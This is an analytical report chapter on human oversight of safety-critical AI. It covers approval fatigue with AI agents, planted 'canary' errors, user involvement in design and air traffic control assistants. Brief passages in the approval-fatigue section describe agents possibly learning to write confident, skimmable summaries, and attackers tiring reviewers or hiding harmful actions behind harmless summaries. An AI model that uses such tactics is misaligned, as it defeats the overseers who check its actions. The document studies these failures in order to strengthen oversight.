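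The study did not measure whether the new screens would help people catch more errors, and overseers may not enjoy the work that keeps patients safe. Some participants, for example, liked to concentrate on tests that were easy and pleasant to grade. A doctor who did the same with X-rays would probably miss the difficult images on which she and the software are both likely to fail. Still, it is useful to know that participants found checking everything frustrating, because many oversight plans amount to that.

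### Approval fatigue and AI agents

The problem grows with AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal and often ask a person to approve them. Users who see one harmless request after another may start clicking "approve" without reading. This habit, called approval fatigue, resembles alert fatigue, except that ignoring an alert leaves things as they are, while approving a request lets the agent act.

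Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. Overseers must follow an agent's plan, actions and explanations, which may appear faster than anyone can read. They also get less practice at the underlying task, as did the plant operators Bainbridge described.

They also describe a feedback loop that is plausible but has not been observed. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely.

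The evidence for lasting damage to overseers' skills is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' accounts of losing concentration and an experiment that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measured how well professionals oversee agents over several years. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on deskilling.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas people must authorise an agent's actions while its plan is still unfolding. Measurements by the AI company Anthropic give the objection some support. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), they suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often.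 These users may have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, though the measurements do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and records help but won't solve the problem, because overseers still need time and attention to read them, and a wrong explanation can mislead. They propose combining better tools with changes to how people work, such as breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They also suggest having overseers record their own view first, although this did not help doctors in the heart-sound experiment.

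Asking for fewer approvals looks more promising. Suppose a hospital pharmacist has ten minutes a day to review an agent's requests. If the agent asks 200 times, she has three seconds for each request, but if it asks only about the ten most dangerous actions, she has a minute. The hospital then has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and she won't catch any mistakes among the other 190. Automatic checks can catch some of them, such as a dose above a fixed limit.

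Fewer requests would also give attackers less to exploit. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to try to tire reviewers into approving harmful actions, or to hide those actions behind harmless-looking summaries.

A hospital could check whether the pharmacist is still paying attention by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, among the requests. If she approves a planted overdose, the hospital knows her review is failing and can give her a break or reduce the number of requests. The canaries must never reach a patient, and staff may see them as surveillance, especially if managers use the results in performance reviews. But they would measure how many errors an overseer catches, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure this.

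## Involving users at every stage of development

A final usability test can show that nurses misread a medical device's screen, but by then the maker has already chosen the problem, the data and the design. Many researchers therefore want the people who will use a safety-critical system to take part from the choice of the problem until well after release. This is a demanding form of human-centred design, in which developers start from users' tasks and settings and test each version with users.

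### The argument and its premises

Gould and Lewis (1985) set out an influential early version of this approach at IBM. Their paper, *Designing for Usability*, gave designers three principles: study users and their tasks directly from the start, measure how people do real work with simulations and prototypes, and fix and retest the design as often as necessary. Cockton (2008), in *Revisiting Usability's Three Key Principles*, quotes Gould and Lewis's description of the user as "a co-processor of largely unpredictable behaviour" that comes without a data sheet. Designers therefore have to meet users to learn how they will behave, because they can't look it up as they would for a chip.

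ISO's international standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019) lists user involvement throughout design and development among its six principles of human-centred design. Users may help with the design, supply information or evaluate proposed versions. For AI, the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) similarly recommends studying the real conditions of use before and alongside technical tests, and monitoring how people and AI perform together after release. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) go furthest in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, concluding that developers must involve users at all stages.

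Put together, these works make roughly the following argument:

1. An AI system can do its job safely only if people are able to use it as intended, in the place where they really work.
2. Developers cannot work out from their desks how people will use it.
3. Users know things about the work that developers do not, and their behaviour reveals more.
4. Many of their needs become clear only when they have a version to react to.
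5. A missed need costs more to fix late than early.
6. Developers should therefore involve users at every stage.

The first two premises have good support. The National Academies committee uses the Thai eye clinics as its example of what happens when developers ignore the conditions of use. The Duke nurses' experience is good evidence for the fourth premise, because they discovered some of what they needed only when they used Sepsis Watch on real shifts.

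The inference that users should therefore be involved at every stage is weaker. A developer could learn a great deal by watching nurses work and testing prototypes with them, without involving them in choosing which problem to solve or which data to use. Involving users also doesn't guarantee that developers will find a fault. Boeing tested MCAS in simulators with pilots and still missed the problem.

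### The DNV review

The review by Bach and colleagues has four authors, three of whom work for DNV, a Norwegian company that sells assurance, or independent checks that a system is fit for its purpose. The team searched four databases for peer-reviewed studies published between January 2011 and April 2023. To qualify, a study had to report empirical results about an AI system in a safety-critical industry and involve its intended users. Three reviewers screened the articles independently, and the fourth author helped them settle disagreements.

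The review included 24 of 640 articles and identified seven factors that influence how people and AI interact. *Unpacking Human-AI interaction (HAII) in safety-critical industries* (Bach, 2023) summarises an earlier version, which included 13 of 481 articles and identified five factors.

| Factor | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users' perceptions and attitudes | 16 | Users trusted the AI more when its diagnosis was "malignant" than when it was "benign" |
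| Users' expectations and experience | 14 | Some doctors expected accurate predictions, while others only wanted to know where to look |
| Interface and features | 13 | Users wanted to open further details only when they needed them |
| The AI's output | 13 | Users wanted recommendations they could act on |
| Explainability and interpretability | 12 | Explanations improved users' understanding but did not guarantee their trust |
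| Users' characteristics | 10 | Lack of familiarity with AI made the interaction worse |
| How people use the AI | 6 | Pathologists used a map meant for assessing the model to decide where to look again |

The best evidence for involving the real users comes from tests of a robot that helps people with Parkinson's disease sort their medicines. Tests with students were mostly positive. When patients tried the robot, they found that its procedure differed from their own, and its speech, shape and size also worried them.

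The 24 studies are a poor test of the conclusion, though. The review included only studies that involved users, so it cannot compare systems developed with and without them. Sixteen studies relied only on subjective measures, such as questionnaires and interviews, which may be a poor indicator of safety. Bach and colleagues cite an experiment in which people performed worse with the designs they liked and trusted most.

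The studies were also small, with an average of 27 participants, and most research of this kind observes people only briefly. The reviewers estimated that 16 of the 24 systems had not got beyond a proof of concept or a laboratory test, and that none had been proven in its operating environment. This is a serious gap because the review is mainly about whether people can use AI as intended where they work.

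The review better supports a more modest recommendation to test each system with the people who will use it. Results from other people or similar products may not carry over. For example, one pathology tool in the review made its users 35 per cent more efficient, while another added 77 seconds to the task because its users had to interpret and check its output.

DNV has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since developers who accept it may buy more assurance. The review takes its definition of an AI system from DNV's own recommended practice. DNV's *Optimizing Human-AI Collaboration for Trustworthy and Responsible Industrial AI* turns the findings into advice for industry and ends by directing readers to the company's services. This does not make the review wrong, and the researchers registered their plan publicly and are open about several of the review's limits. The advice improves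 on the review by adding the need for suitable infrastructure, which the clinics in Thailand badly lacked.

### What users can add at each stage

The collapsed-lung software from the night shift shows what involvement at every stage could mean. The contributions in this table are invented.

| Stage | What users could contribute |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Night doctors explain that they wait hours for a radiologist's report, which may matter more than a missed flag |
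| Defining intended use | Radiographers point out that most night images come from portable machines |
| Data and labels | A radiologist notices that many images labelled "collapsed lung" already show the tube used to treat it, so the software may learn to find tubes |
| Prototypes | A doctor clicks on the wrong patient when the list re-sorts itself |
| Simulation | Doctors answer calls about other patients while the software misses a collapsed lung |
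| Trial operation | Ward staff find that flags arrive after the doctor has already seen the patient |
| Training | Experienced doctors choose real cases in which the software was wrong |
| Monitoring after release | Nurses report that doctors have stopped opening images without a flag |

Different people have the relevant knowledge at each stage. ISO counts as users the people who operate a system, use its output or maintain it. For example, a radiologist who checks the labels may never work a night shift, and a junior doctor may know nothing about how the developer collected the images. A single user representative would probably lack much of the knowledge needed.

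Users are most often absent when developers choose the problem. Cockton remarks that the technology usually exists before anyone thinks about its users. Penda's clinical officers could influence when AI Consult interrupted them and which tests it suggested, but OpenAI had already built the language model. In such cases, "every stage" can only mean every stage of adapting the model to the work. ISO similarly allows suitable representatives to stand in for users when a product's market is large and scattered.

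Software updates make it more important to involve users in the later stages. The National Academies committee wants users to test each update before release, especially if it changes what they see or how the system behaves. The committee also recommends a store of incident reports where users and supervisors can record strange or wrong behaviour. Users can notice a change that the developer has no reason to look for, such as a new scanner on the ward that produces darker images.

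Many software teams now work in sprints of a few weeks and deliver a usable version early. This gives users frequent chances to react, but a team that looks at one small part at a time can miss needs that span the whole job. The committee describes a proposed "sprint 0", in which the team studies the work and drafts a design for the whole system before the other sprints begin.

### An assistant for air traffic controllers

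At an airport with one runway, tower controllers have to fit landings and take-offs into a single queue. The European research project HAIKU is developing software to help them, called the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA). Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, describe how they reviewed its design with users.

Suppose a Ryanair flight is due to land first, a KLM flight to take off second, and a British Airways flight to land third. ISA shows this order as numbers on the electronic strips that represent the aircraft on the controller's screen. If the British Airways aircraft approaches faster than expected, the gap becomes too short for the take-off, so ISA moves the landing to second. The controller can ask why, and can change the order if she disagrees.

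A human factors specialist leads the review. The rest of the team consists of AI developers, the client responsible for the design, and one or more operational users who have tried the system in a simulation or mock-up. Their work has three main parts, which they can repeat as the design changes:

- *Requirements:* The team answers 160 questions about matters such as the display, teamwork, trust and what happens when the AI fails. If the design does not meet a relevant requirement, the designers have to change it. The team can postpone a question if it is too early to judge.
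- *Task analysis:* The team draws a timeline of what the controller and ISA each work out and do as a situation develops. This can show where one of them lacks information that the other has.
- *Hazard review:* The team goes through the timeline and considers what could go wrong with procedures, equipment, surroundings and people.

For ISA, the hazard review used four situations.

| Situation | What the team concluded |
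|---|---|
| An aircraft speeds up, and the controller accepts or rejects the new order | ISA must adapt to her decision, and she must keep track of what ISA is doing |
| The connection between ISA and the screen fails, so the order is out of date | She must always be able to see whether the connection works |
| Flight-school aircraft appear unannounced and have no electronic strips | ISA must fit in the strips that she creates by hand |
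| A new controller takes over while the order is changing | The handover checklist needs a short briefing on ISA, and the current order must be clear at a glance |

The failed connection is especially dangerous because an old sequence can look just like a current one. Bainbridge wanted designers to make this kind of hidden fault obvious.

In the first simulation exercise, some participants missed the arrows that mark a change of order. Users also found some explanations unclear. The review team recorded both problems but still answered "yes" when asked whether the display was uncluttered and whether controllers could tell that a situation had been resolved. A design can therefore pass the checklist even after users have exposed a flaw in it. The team also decided that the question about fatigue from prolonged use did not apply, which is hard to accept because the software would presumably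 run throughout a controller's shift.

Kirwan and colleagues report that the method led to changes that designers and users both welcomed. They give no figures for how controllers performed with and without ISA, so the exercise shows that the method can find problems but not that it makes a runway safer. A further simulation could give controllers an outdated or badly chosen sequence and count how many notice. If ISA came into use, the airport could record how often controllers changed its sequence and what happened next.

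A second European project, SafeTeam, has produced a similar method for non-specialists. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the method begins with task analysis and interviews, moves on to design principles and ends with an assessment of the proposed design.

### The European levels of human-AI teaming

ISA leaves the decision to the controller, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also expects systems that will make decisions themselves. It sorts them into four main levels. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists the sublevels, and Kirwan and colleagues describe what they would mean in practice.

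| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision |
| 1A | Assists people, for example by analysing information |
| 1B | Helps people decide |
| 2A (cooperation) | Completes tasks when the operator asks |
| 2B (collaboration) | Takes the initiative, carries out tasks and negotiates with human colleagues |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can intervene |
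| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can intervene |

By this description, ISA seems closest to level 1B. Success with ISA would not prove that the same method works at level 2B, where the AI acts on its own initiative and keeps changing the situation the controller must respond to. A controller can see from a paper mock-up where a number will appear, but she can't learn much from it about negotiating with software in heavy traffic. Users of level 2B systems would need realistic simulation much earlier.

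EASA has not yet turned the levels into a complete set of rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported in November that the agency had published its first regulatory proposal on AI and would take comments for three months. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and includes guidance on human factors. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that in September the agency was moving towards those requirements.

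The work also supports the EU AI Act. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the task, refers to the part of the Act that contains the article on human oversight. EASA has so far released draft technical guidance for comment on level 3, which covers operations where the human user may be far away or absent.

### Does involvement cause success?

Most of the evidence for involving users comes from successful projects that involved them. *Designing for Usability* relied on the example of an IBM voicemail system. *On designing for usability* (1986) credits similar principles with a major role in another successful system. The National Academies committee contrasts the Thai clinics with clinical tools that succeeded after much back-and-forth between developers and users.

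Such cases show how involving users can help, but not how often it does. A project with enough money and patient managers to consult users can also hire good engineers, so its success may not be due to the consultation. Developers are also less likely to write up a system that failed despite years of workshops with users.

Cockton argues that even the original case is weak. The IBM team worked out its principles during the voicemail project, so it could not have followed them from the start. He finds few convincing examples of early user research or measurement in the team's later work either, and thinks the designers relied more on ordinary design practice. He accepts that the principles have often been effective but does not think the published cases prove it.

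One of Cockton's own examples partly supports the principles. During testing, a user suggested a box for messages that still needed action, and IBM added it. Cockton says that basic knowledge of human memory could have led the designers to the idea. He may be right, but they had not thought of it before the user suggested it.

A fairer test would randomly assign controllers to use ISA as it was before or after the users' changes, and measure how quickly each group noticed a wrong sequence. This would show whether users' suggestions improve performance as well as satisfaction, though it would not settle whether users should help choose the problem.

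### Users who cannot foresee their own work

People are often bad at predicting how they will behave with a machine, as the experiment with the false engine alert showed. Predicting is even harder when the job does not exist yet, because a controller who has never worked with an AI colleague can only guess what she would want from one.

The usual reply is to give users something to try instead of asking them for predictions. ISO accepts that many needs emerge only during development, as designers learn about the work and users respond to possible solutions. This suggests that users' accounts are valuable for learning about their present work, such as which machine takes the night images, but that developers have to watch them use the AI, including when it is wrong, to find out how they will respond to it.

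Trials of prototypes only partly answer the objection because, like the usability tests that regulators require, they are too short to show habits that form over months. Bach and colleagues admit that their seven factors leave out how long and how often people use a system. This is a good reason to keep involving users after release, when habits have formed, but not to leave them out earlier.

### Volunteers and ordinary users

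People who volunteer to help design an AI system often like technology or have time to spare. ISO says participants should reflect the range of intended users, but it can be hard to tell whether they do. Only ten of the 24 studies in the DNV review fully reported the share of women among their participants, and only six fully reported ages.

A larger group may not solve the problem. Suppose a confusing alert would mislead 30 per cent of ordinary nurses but only 5 per cent of enthusiasts. The formula for small usability tests then gives these chances that the alert misleads at least one participant.

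| Participants | Chance that the problem appears |
|---|---|
| 15 ordinary nurses | 99.5% |
| 15 enthusiasts | 54% |
| 104 enthusiasts | 99.5% |

Finding the problem as reliably would take about seven times as many enthusiasts, or 104. Only about five of them would have trouble, so the developer might still dismiss the problem as rare.

Developers can reduce this bias by visiting users at work instead of inviting them to workshops. A researcher who spends a night on a hospital's busiest ward will meet doctors who have no time to attend a workshop. The hospital can also pay staff for taking part and cover their shifts, which makes it easier to recruit people who would not otherwise volunteer.

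### The cost in time

Involving users takes them away from patients or aircraft and can delay a useful system. The time required varies widely. Each of the three analyses in the HAIKU method typically takes one to five days, plus preparation. If four people attend all three, they spend a total of 12 to 60 working days, excluding preparation. Duke spent 8,000 hours on Sepsis Watch, or 1,000 eight-hour days, but that covered developing and introducing the whole system.

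ISO asserts that human-centred design makes a project more likely to finish on time and within budget. That is plausible if the users find an expensive flaw early enough. Let *c* be the cost of a review, *e* the cost of fixing a flaw early and *L* the cost of fixing it after release. The review saves money on average if the chance that it finds such a flaw, which the team would otherwise have missed until release, is greater than

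*c* / (*L* − *e*).

Suppose a review with users takes 40 working days and might find a flaw that would take 10 days to fix early and 410 after release. The review saves time on average if the chance that it finds such a flaw exceeds 10 per cent. The case for a review is stronger in safety-critical work, because this calculation leaves out anyone the flaw might injure. It is weaker for a tenth workshop with the same five people, who have probably already raised most of the problems they can see.

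If the system works, the delay can also lead to deaths. A hospital with a good sepsis warning system should not spend an extra year perfecting the colours of its display. It could start using the system in one department, with close monitoring, and let users improve the details there.

### The power to change or stop a system

A company can hold many workshops and still ignore everything users tell it. Token consultation may even do harm, because managers can cite the workshops when someone later questions the design. ISO notes that participation can increase users' acceptance and commitment, which is a benefit if the system is good but not if it is dangerous.

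Users have more control over a system when they can get it changed than when they are only consulted. Duke's nurses and Penda's officers both had enough influence to get their software changed. In the HAIKU method, designers must respond when a requirement is not met. But users judge the requirements together with the client and the developers, and Kirwan and colleagues do not describe any right for controllers to stop the project.

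Gould and Lewis also cared about control, but they wanted to give it to specialists. According to Cockton, they proposed a single group with authority over the whole user interface, including the software, manuals and training. He sees this partly as a struggle for power inside IBM. Specialists can defend users' interests against a hurried manager, but they may give way on problems that night-shift staff would not accept, because they do not have to work with the result themselves.

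The case of the Austin school buses shows that reporting a problem can achieve little without the power to act on it. The school district reported violations involving its buses to Waymo but could not make the company keep its cars off the roads during school journeys. The district was not a user of the cars, but its pupils bore the risk. Bach and colleagues suggest counting people affected by AI-assisted decisions, such as patients, as users, and the same reasoning would cover the pupils.

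An unlimited veto for users would create its own problems, because their choices could harm other people. Staff may reject a safe system because they fear it will replace them, a concern that appears in the DNV review. They may also keep a dangerous system because they like it, as some drivers probably would with a car that lets them look at their phones.

Before a trial starts, a hospital could instead agree with its staff on measurable limits, such as the minimum share of the software's misses that doctors must catch. Any doctor could suspend the software during her shift if it seemed dangerous. A safety officer independent of the developer and the project's managers would then examine the evidence and decide whether to restart it. This would let users act in an emergency without making their preferences decide whether the software is safe.

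The power to stop a system is useful only if people can work without it. If the hospital switched off the X-ray software for a night, it would go back to its ordinary reading queue. But switching off a sequence assistant in heavy traffic could be dangerous if the controllers had not planned a sequence by themselves for years. The airport would therefore have to keep enough trained staff and give them regular practice without the assistant, so that they could safely use their right to stop it.
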